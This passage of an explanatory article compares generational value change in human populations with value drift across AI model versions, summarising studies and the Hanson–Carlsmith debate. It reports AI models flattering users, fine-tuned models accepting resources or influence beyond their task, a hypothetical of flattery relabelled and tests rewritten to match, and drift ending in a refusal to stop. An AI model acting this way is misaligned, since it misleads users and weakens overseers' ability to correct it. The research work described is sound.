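- Has the gap followed the same people as they aged? This one has lasted for about three decades, which is much better evidence than the single election of 1972.
- How fast would it work? If newcomers are 20 points more Democratic than the voters who die, replacement adds a third of a point a year, or 1.3 points between presidential elections. The Democratic share of the two-party vote fell by about 3 points between 2020 and 2024 alone.
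- Who are the next newcomers? People who will first vote for president in 2032 include children who are now 12. By Ghitza and colleagues' weights, most of what will shape their loyalties has not happened yet.
- Can people join the group in other ways? Immigrants become citizens and adults earn degrees, so the electorate born since 1973 will gain members who were not in the earlier surveys.
- Will the young vote? A 20-point lead among people who mostly stay at home is worth less than a 10-point lead among people who turn out.
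- What will the losing party do? Parties can change their policies and candidates to win back a majority, as Trump's gains among non-white voters showed. Forecasts of religious decline have less of this problem, because nothing regularly pushes the religious and the non-religious towards half the population each.

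## Where the values of deployed AI systems change

The answers that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give to moral and political questions also change over time, and researchers can ask how much of that change comes from replacement. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text using billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. A model version is one trained release with its own weights. These normally stay fixed after release, so the version doesn't learn from its users' conversations. Researchers usually infer a model's values from its answers, for example how often it supports immigration or flatters the user.

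In that sense, the values of a deployed system can change in four ways:

| What happens | Closest match in a human population | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces one version with another | Cohort replacement | The developer chooses the successor and the date |
| Someone trains a released version further | Within-cohort change | The training produces new weights, and the old version may stay in use |
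| Instructions, memory or the conversation so far shift the answers | Period effect, if a new instruction reaches every user at once | Most conversations affect only one user, and the weights stay the same |
| Users or their tasks change | Period effect on the total | The system would still answer any given question as before, so this is more like a survey that changes its questions |

Replacement can happen much faster among AI systems than in a human population. A developer can move every user to a new version overnight, so even a very fast change in values could come from replacement alone.

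Whether a change counts as replacement or as change within a version also depends on how one defines a version. A company that trains a version further has strictly made a new one, because the weights differ. If it keeps the old name, outsiders will see one version that changed.

### An example with two versions

Suppose a company offers versions A and B of an assistant. Version A flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers and version B in 20 percent. At the start, A writes 80 percent of the answers, but a year later B writes 80 percent.

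| | Version A | Version B | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% of use, 10% flattering | 20% of use, 20% flattering | 12% flattering |
| End, if neither version changes | 20% of use, 10% flattering | 80% of use, 20% flattering | 18% flattering |
| End, if each version rises by 2 points | 20% of use, 12% flattering | 80% of use, 22% flattering | 20% flattering |

In the second row, flattery rises by 6 points although neither version has changed. In the third row it rises by 8 points, which split as follows:

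- replacement = rise in B's share of use × gap between the versions' average rates = 0.6 × (21 − 11) = 6 points
- change within versions = each version's average share × its own rise = (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 2) = 2 points

Unlike Firebaugh's method, this calculation needs no regression, and the parts add up exactly to the total change. When the versions change by different amounts, the split depends on the formula used. If only B changes, from 20 to 25 percent, the total rises by 10 points. The formulas above give 7.5 points to replacement and 2.5 to change within versions. Multiplying the shift in use by the starting rates instead gives 6 and 4. Both splits are legitimate, so analysts should state which one they use.

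The 2 points of change within versions could have occurred without anyone altering the weights. Suppose version A flatters the user in 5 percent of answers about computer code and 25 percent of answers about personal problems. If personal problems grow from 25 to 35 percent of its answers, and the rest are about code, its overall rate of flattery rises from 10 to 12 percent, though its rate for each kind of request stays the same.

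### Successive versions from one developer

Replacing models changes the values that chatbots express, but not in a steady direction. *Changing Tunes* tracked how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right, and the shifts often coincided with new versions. That timing suggests that replacement caused the shifts, although some of the movement may have happened between releases.

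*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how evenly models treat contrasting political requests, in both tone and helpfulness. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 41 percent for GPT-4 to 65 percent for GPT-5, fell to 43 percent for GPT-5.2 and recovered to 57 percent for GPT-5.5. Scores for xAI's Grok rose from 54 percent for Grok 3 to 68 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, then fell to 48 percent for Grok 4.3. Religious change in Britain could be forecast because each new cohort was less religious than the one before, but a forecast that extended the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have been wrong at the next release.

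The size of the change also varies. *Value Portrait* (2025) found minimal differences between three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, though scores for values such as benevolence and self-direction gradually declined. It found a large shift between two versions of Mistral Small, a French company's model. *The Moving Target* compared three successive generations in each of four families of openly available models, using five tests of traits such as truthfulness and bias. Scores differed between neighbouring generations by much more than chance would explain. A safety score is therefore reliable only for the version that was tested.

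A new version can also respond differently to its users. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared the 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Gemma 3 adapted its answers more to users who stated their ideology, but it was not more sensitive to political wording in general. When a new version adapts more to its users, a change in who uses it will shift its average answer further.

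Comparing finished versions can't show why they differ, because developers change many parts of training at once. *Framing the Narrative* recommends comparing successive snapshots from a single training run.

### Which stage of training sets the values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Value Drifts*. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text. They then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally use pairs of answers to train it towards the preferred one (preference optimization). Bhatia and colleagues put four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, through the last two stages and saved snapshots along the way. They asked each snapshot 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

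Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction of the change depended on the training examples. One Llama model became 38 points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Most of the shift came in the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more neutral. Both collections were meant to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in values was a side effect.

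Preference optimization with two widely used datasets usually changed the models' values much less. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely realigns the values set earlier, but their figures include sizeable exceptions. On climate change, one method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points and another by 20, more than Alpaca had moved the Llama model on immigration.

The usual datasets have a weak effect because the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and seldom in the position they take. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization strongly reinforced positions the model already favoured, but moved it only partway towards the opposite ones. Another method, which penalizes departures from the starting model, still changed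 answers on immigration by at most 2 points. Early training therefore has a lasting influence partly because developers choose later data and methods that preserve it.

### Text written by or about earlier models

The WildChat result also shows that one model can influence another. The conversations in WildChat are with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers, and 72 percent of the relevant examples were neutral. Models from Meta and Alibaba became more neutral after training on these conversations. Replacing a model version therefore doesn't necessarily remove its tendencies, because its developer or other companies may train later models on its answers.

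In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a form of transmission they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers then named cats as its favourite animal more often. If traits could pass through text that never mentions them, developers could not filter them out by reading the training data.

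Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. A Qwen student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 13 percent, close to the 9 percent for an untrained student.

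These results make hidden transmission an unlikely explanation for broad similarities between successive versions. But they come mainly from two small open models, and Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably through OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public.

Training text about AI can also affect a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' score for misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Reports of one version's misconduct could therefore make the next version behave slightly worse, unless the developer filters them out or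 counterbalances them.

### Training a released version further

Businesses often train a released model on their own material, for instance to answer medical questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how such training can affect unrelated behaviour. He trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked the models 30 questions, each in six wordings, to test whether they would decline resources, access or influence beyond what their task required.

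Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that declined the extra power, compared with the same model trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
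| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen with reasoning on behaved like a model trained on good advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often. Anyone who tested only the default setting, which has reasoning on, would have concluded that the training did no harm, and the problem would have appeared once a customer turned reasoning off to save money.

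Kaplan also gave every version of the models the questions twice to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The two sets of answers differed significantly in 2 of 40 comparisons, as one would expect by chance. The smallest change the test could detect was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on and about 6.5 to 11 points in the other models. The unmodified Qwen's score varied by up to 3 points from one rented server to another, so a 2-point difference between two dates may not reflect a change in the model.

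A single overall score can also hide change. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the total didn't change, although the scores for self-interest and acceptance of human oversight did. Kaplan's figures show that fixed tests can miss large changes within a version, but he caused those changes deliberately in two small models, so the figures don't measure how much ordinary updates alter commercial systems.

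### Conversations and instructions

A conversation can shift a model's answers without changing its weights. Kaplan placed 100 earlier medical exchanges in front of each question, as if Qwen had already given the advice. With reasoning enabled, even wholly harmful advice produced little or no change, whereas training on such advice had produced a 12-point fall.

Political role-play also had little effect. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models on 20 scenarios with four stages each. No model's average moved by more than 8.5 points between the first and last stages, on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal).

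Explicit pressure moves models further, though often not for long. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and another model playing the user. They steered the assistant towards one of two values, such as personal freedom or security, while the user pushed for the same value or the opposite one. They tested 570 combinations of model, scenario, pressure and steering method across three models, and estimated the assistant's leaning at each turn from its internal activity.

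Without steering, all three models favoured freedom over security and concern for others over power. When assistant and user pushed in opposite directions, the value the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. Liscio and colleagues conclude that a model's existing bias determines the outcome. However, two equal pushes that cancelled each other would produce much the same result, because the model would stay at its starting point, on the side it already favoured. The 39 cases therefore show that steering rarely overcomes a model's starting position, but they do not show that the bias actively resists steering.

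The averages also don't show how quickly the steering faded. In one set of conversations, the developer-style instructions told the assistant to favour freedom and the user argued for security. Qwen's leaning towards freedom started at 2.1 on the researchers' scale, fell below 0.5 by the second turn and stayed there. The larger Llama model's leaning declined gradually from 1.1 to 0.4, while the smaller one's held steady. If only the first answer had been tested, the instructions would have appeared to work in all three models.

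The fading looks more like temporary influences around a baseline than like active updating, to use the terms Kiley and Vaisey applied to people. The comparison is limited because the simulated user kept pushing throughout. The method of reading values from internal activity was also only moderately accurate, and real users may argue differently.

### Agents with memory

Influences on a system could last longer if it remembers earlier conversations. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) simulated a society of 1,238 agents based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each agent had a biography and an assigned position on two scales, from traditional to secular and from concern with survival to self-expression. The agents discussed topics such as unemployment benefits and retirement age in pairs, and each had about six conversations. After every conversation,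 the system stored a summary of what the agent had argued and whether its values had shifted, then used that summary in later conversations.

The next table shows how many agents clearly expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations, and how many drifted afterwards. For the middle column, Atif and colleagues removed the biographies of 82 agents and left only the assigned values.

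| Model playing the agents | Faithful at the start | Faithful at the start, without biographies | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 6.4% |

More than half of the agents never clearly took on the values they were assigned. Agents instructed to be persuasive did especially badly, perhaps because the instruction led the models to produce generally convincing arguments. Ten percent of agents were assigned traditional, survival-oriented values. At the end, 18 percent expressed such values with GPT-4o, 37 percent with Gemini and 39 percent with Gemma. Most of the difference between assigned and final values was present from the first conversations, so comparing only those two would greatly overstate how much discussion changed this society.

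The low drift rates are weaker evidence of stable values than they seem. Atif and colleagues compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two, which would make a late change look smaller. And if an agent is expressing the underlying model's usual values instead of its assigned ones, its stability shows only that the model's usual values are stable. Six conversations are also far fewer than a real assistant with memory may have with one user.

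### When the users change

The average values a chatbot expresses can change because different people use it or because its users bring different problems. *Values in the Wild* (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that the values Claude expresses depend heavily on the values its users express. If its users became more traditional, Claude's answers probably would too, even if its weights and instructions stayed the same.

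Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closest to doing the two-version calculation on real data, though they divide conversations by topic instead of version. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, or to make judgments or take actions that don't reflect their own values. They used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

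The share of such conversations rose over the year but stayed below 10 percent. Riskier topics became more common, which alone would raise the overall share. But the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't explain the whole increase.

The sharpest rise came around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new versions alone explain it, because the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping on the release date. But if users moved to the new versions gradually, replacement alone would also produce a gradual rise, as in the example of versions A and B. Comparing old and new versions on the same topics in the same month would help settle this.

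The users who give ratings may have changed as well. Suppose that 5 of 100 rated conversations are problematic and 20 others are complaints about simple errors. If a better model eliminates those errors and the complaints about them, the problematic share rises from 5 percent to 6.25 percent, although the number of problematic conversations is the same. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, which would be a within-cohort change in people rather than in the AI system.

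### What to record

A model's name doesn't reliably identify the system that produced an answer. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) noted that outsiders could not tell when or how OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) gives a recent example. In mid-August 2025, a test of ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When a second group repeated the test under the same model name in early October, they found more helpful behaviour than harmful. Results for the older GPT-4o were about the same on both dates, so a difference in how the two groups ran the test probably doesn't explain the reversal.

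Even an exact version label may not guarantee that a model's values stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one tendency in a model's moral judgments halved in seven weeks under an unchanged identifier, while a related tendency stayed the same to three decimal places. The cause was probably in the software that runs the model, but the provider had announced no change.

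Such changes can be sudden. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) questioned several chatbots every day before the American midterm elections and measured how much their answers differed between days. Even an unchanged model's answers vary, because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a change in the model shows in how much the difference grows as the interval lengthens. For most models, answers about presidential actions differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more when given 25 days apart than when given one day apart. For Mistral's, the increase was about 0.3 points, mostly because of one change to the system mid-month.

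To separate replacement from change within versions, a developer or auditor would therefore need to record several things:

- Which weights produced each answer, and on what date.
- The system prompt, stored memory, reasoning setting and serving software in use at the time.
- The type of task and, as far as privacy allows, the type of user.
- The answers of every version to a fixed set of questions, with repeated runs to measure random variation.
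- Which AI judge scored the answers. A new judge could create a false trend, like a new survey question, so the same judge should score the old and new answers.

With these records, an analyst could calculate how much of the change came from replacement, then look for the source of any change within a version. If version A's flattery rises from 10 to 12 percent in ordinary use but not on the fixed questions, asked with the same settings and an empty memory, the likely cause is a change in its users, their tasks or what it has stored about them. If flattery also rises on the fixed questions, someone has probably changed the weights or the software.

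Auditors also need access to old versions, or at least to their answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July by running the same scripted conversations about abortion. The comparison was possible only because the researcher had saved Grok 3's answers. Grok 3 is no longer available, so auditors can't ask it new questions.

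## Whether generational change is a sound comparison for AI

The comparison between human generations and AI systems can serve as an argument in three steps:

1. A human population can move away from its forebears' commitments although few adults renounce anything.
2. The values of AI systems also depend on surroundings that change, such as the text they learn from, the people who use them and the market in which their developers compete.
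3. AI systems' values may therefore move away from their makers' values without any act of rebellion.

Britain is good evidence for the first step because replacement accounts for its religious decline, though many people had probably given up a childhood religion before they were old enough to be surveyed. In other cases, large numbers of adults changed their minds, as they did about same-sex marriage and as white Southerners did about the Democratic Party. So the first step describes one way societies can change, though not the usual way.

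The second step is weaker for AI than for children. A child absorbs the surrounding culture whether or not the parents approve. New surroundings have a lasting effect on a model mostly through the text, examples and user ratings that its developer chooses, even though developers often fail to foresee the effects of those choices.

The conclusion is only that values may move, so it still follows. But those values must be compared with a fixed point, because the makers can change too. If a company and its assistant both become more tolerant of flattery, they may agree at every release and still end up far from where they began. If the company instead changes its policy but keeps an old version of the assistant in service, the two will differ even though the assistant has not changed, for the same reason that segregationist voters and the national Democratic Party differed in 1964.

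### Hanson's case

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, defends a stronger comparison in *On Value Drift*. He argues that human values have always drifted, apparently in a random walk with no obvious limit, so people who worry about drift have no special reason to worry about AI. He lists several causes, including "internal drift", in which creatures change their own values, and "influence drift", in which influence passes to different creatures. Cohort replacement is a case of influence drift.

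This distinction matters for any plan to build AI systems with fixed values. Hanson thinks such systems may be possible, but that the overall balance of values would still shift if some systems gained influence faster than others. Suppose 90 percent of systems permanently hold one set of values and 10 percent another, and the ratio of the second group to the first grows by 10 percent a year. The groups will be equal in size after about 23 years, even though no system has changed its values. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* likewise argues that a world government's values would keep evolving as the make-up of society changed.

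Hanson also claims that AIs are literally our descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense are now in culture. He argues that developers are giving AI systems tendencies to value friendship, music, law and democracy, and that these systems will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help build. He considers it an evolutionary mistake to fight one's descendants for being strange.

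The argument depends largely on the definition, which establishes that AIs inherit something from people, but not how much, or whether they inherit what people care about most. Natural selection also doesn't determine what people should want. A mother may reasonably object to her son's cruelty even though he is her descendant.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson reaches his conclusion without relying on AI. He assumes that humans are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Human descendants would then soon have very different values and might come into conflict with ancestors who were still alive.

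Cohort replacement can't produce that fiftyfold acceleration. British religious affiliation fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Fifty times that rate is about 34 points a year, and replacement can produce at most 1.7. Adults would have to make up the rest by changing their minds about twelve times as fast as Americans did on same-sex marriage when opinion was shifting most quickly. AI systems don't have this limit. Hanson writes in *AI is Acceleration* that most of the problems people have with AI are problems with the future, which AI might bring sooner. But if only digital minds can change that fast, their speed is a reason to treat AI separately. He can reply that slower human drift would eventually go just as far, though people would have much longer to respond to it.

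### Cultural drift among digital minds

In his later posts, Hanson uses "cultural drift" for a narrower problem. He thinks competition between cultures has become too weak to eliminate harmful norms, so the dominant world culture is becoming worse at sustaining itself. He sees falling fertility as a symptom. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he asks whether AIs and emulations (digital copies of human brains) would have the same problem. They could, because they would also take their norms from their culture. But he expects them to face much stronger selection, because people could copy them so cheaply that their wages would fall to subsistence level. He is unsure whether their cultures would be more varied than ours, and sees no reason to expect a different natural rate of internal drift.

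Hanson is a little more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* He suggests that market competition might produce self-sustaining AI cultures, as long as people don't shield AIs from the market or pass laws tying them to human culture. He had earlier treated value drift as a fact of life that nobody could yet change, but here he treats one form of it as a danger from which AI might save civilization.

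This defense may weaken the comparison more than he acknowledges. He calls a culture adaptive if it survives and spreads. Competition might preserve friendship and democracy among AIs if these practices helped AIs win customers and resources, and eliminate the practices if they didn't. The stronger the selection, the less one can rely on the cultural inheritance that made AIs our descendants.

Hanson comes closest to describing cohort replacement in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*. He writes that people teach their children but leave each generation free to change its culture as adults, and that the new generation's influence eventually overwhelms that of earlier ones. He wants digital minds to have a similar freedom, and says that strict control of them looks like slavery. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he accepts change as long as it is roughly of the kind and degree that humans would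 have gone through without digital minds. His critics doubt that AI systems would meet this condition.

### Have core values changed?

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace questions Hanson's premise. She suggests that people's instrumental values, what they want as a means to something else, have changed a lot, while core values such as experiencing happiness have changed much less. For example, she would not mind if her taste in food changed, but she would mind if she stopped caring whether she enjoyed her food. She thinks AIs could have any values, whereas biology may limit the values humans can have.

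Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that values concerning family, gender, work and religion really have changed. He also doubts that people know which of their values are core. For example, someone may want profit in order to be liked, or the reverse. A person who can accept losing a favourite song if hip hop survives might also accept losing hip hop if music survives, and he sees no principle for deciding where to stop.

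Researchers who study religion face a milder version of this problem. Many Americans who claim no religion still believe in God or a higher power, so researchers find more change in affiliation than in belief. Describing values more abstractly usually makes them look more stable. Grace's claim is therefore hard to test until someone names the core values and says what would count as losing them.

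Grace's main point doesn't depend on a complete list of what she cares about. She is sure that a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows would lack all of it. Hanson suggests that customers will want AIs with real experiences and that developers could supply them cheaply, but Grace doubts both claims. Surveys of human cohorts can't settle this disagreement, because everyone in them has a human body and had a human childhood. If these keep values within limits, the history of human drift is weak evidence of how far AI values could go.

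### Carlsmith's replies

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument as a charge of prejudice. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or create a worthless world. If neither belief is true, their greater fear of AIs is only favoritism toward their own group.

Carlsmith doubts that Hanson has shown the beliefs to be false. Developers will train AIs to fill human roles, but a system can do a job well without wanting what a human worker would want. Hanson's other safeguard is law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, a choice that depends more on whether the inhabitants respect property than on their tastes. Carlsmith replies that Hanson assumes too readily that laws will still bind AIs once they hold most of the hard power.

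He then grants, for the sake of argument, that human values would drift until the future was worthless by present standards. That would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to seek more influence over later generations, not to accept the same outcome from AI.

Hanson's side can answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be equally glad that nobody had prevented them. He asks instead whether the Greeks would approve of our values on reflection. If Aristotle would have come to agree that slavery is wrong, the change was an improvement by his own standards. Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with such changes. If he is right, we lose the most reassuring explanation for them.

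This is the better argument, and it also applies to religion. A decomposition can show that cohort replacement made Britain less religious, but not whether the churchgoers of 1900 would have approved if they had understood the reasons. A change isn't acceptable just because it was gradual and nobody rebelled.

Hanson is more convincing when he writes that preventing descendants from changing would require "unprecedented powers" over them. Carlsmith shares some of this unease, and in *An even deeper atheism* he questions the standard that people apply to AI. If a small difference in values would ruin a future that a single agent controlled completely, most people could not trust one another with such control either. Human societies have relied partly on shared values, but also on nobody having that much power. He warns that having many AIs instead of one would not be enough, since people need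 some power on their side to protect themselves.

The generational comparison fits worst on the balance of power. New adults gain influence over decades, while their elders still hold most of the offices and property, but a new model version can take over all of its predecessor's work in a day. In Lantz's account, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tells Hanson that the rate of change matters most to him, partly because people have less chance to influence a successor that arrives abruptly.

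### How model versions differ from cohorts

In a human population, losses can build up because each generation raises the next. An AI developer can instead train every version of a model towards the same written standard. Suppose that training always preserves 95 percent of an intended trait. If each version learns the trait only from its predecessor, about 60 percent is left after ten rounds. If the developer returns to the original standard each time, the tenth version still has 95 percent. The generational comparison therefore fits better as models take over the training of their successors. Hanson partly anticipates this in *On Value Drift*, suggesting that the main risk from AI values may come from drift after humans stop overseeing AIs closely.

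Developers can also test a version before releasing it, whereas parents can't inspect an adult before deciding to have a child. Developers can withdraw a bad version and return users to the old one, unless they have published the weights for others to download. They can also keep the old version for comparison. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it retired that model in January 2026. Anthropic can still run the model, but outside researchers generally can't.

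*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) takes this difference much further by considering AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An institution run by such systems could store its values without copying errors, and restart an original copy whenever it had to judge a new situation. The paper argues that the institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, provided that the problem of giving AI the intended values is solved. It doesn't claim that this is likely. Ageing and death have helped keep past institutions from lasting. AI could therefore have the opposite effect to generational change and keep bad values in place, because nobody with different values would ever take over.

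In some ways, AI is harder to correct than a human cohort. A cohort contains people who disagree and can restrain one another, whereas copies of one model version share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Finnveden and colleagues suggest removing random drift by having AI systems with slightly different backgrounds vote on important decisions. If five systems each judge wrongly 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 10 percent of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

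New versions also replace old ones quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists versions of Claude Opus dated May, August and November 2025. At one version every three months, a model would be replaced 100 times in a 25-year human generation. If each replacement moved a trait by half a point in a random direction, the trait would typically end up about 5 points from where it started. If a constant pressure moved it the same way every time, it would end up 50 points away. Scores for successive models have so far risen and fallen, but a lasting commercial reward for flattery, for example, could create such a pressure.

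That pressure would act on the developers too. Hanson writes in *The End of Culture* that cultural decay is now the main way firms lose value. A company that profits from an agreeable assistant may gradually relabel flattery as friendliness and rewrite its tests to match. Its ability to test and withdraw models would then protect its current standards rather than its original ones.

### Watching for slow change as well as disobedience

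The comparison gives developers a reason to test for gradual change across versions as well as sudden disobedience, such as a model ignoring an order to stop. Suppose a test can detect a change of 3 points, and each new version is 2 points more flattering than the last. Every version passes when compared with its predecessor, yet the eleventh is 20 points more flattering than the first. Comparing each version with the oldest one available would reveal the trend by the third version, provided the questions and scoring stay the same.

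Human history shows that values can change without rebellion, but not that AI systems are more likely to drift than to deceive their developers or disobey. It includes no AI systems, so it can't be used to estimate how often they will do any of these things. A flaw can also appear in a single training run, with no series of small steps to observe.

Drift could itself lead to disobedience. If each version gave slightly less weight to human instructions than the one before, a later version might refuse an order that the first would have followed. The refusal would look sudden to anyone who had tested only whether models obeyed, even though the weight given to instructions had been falling for years.
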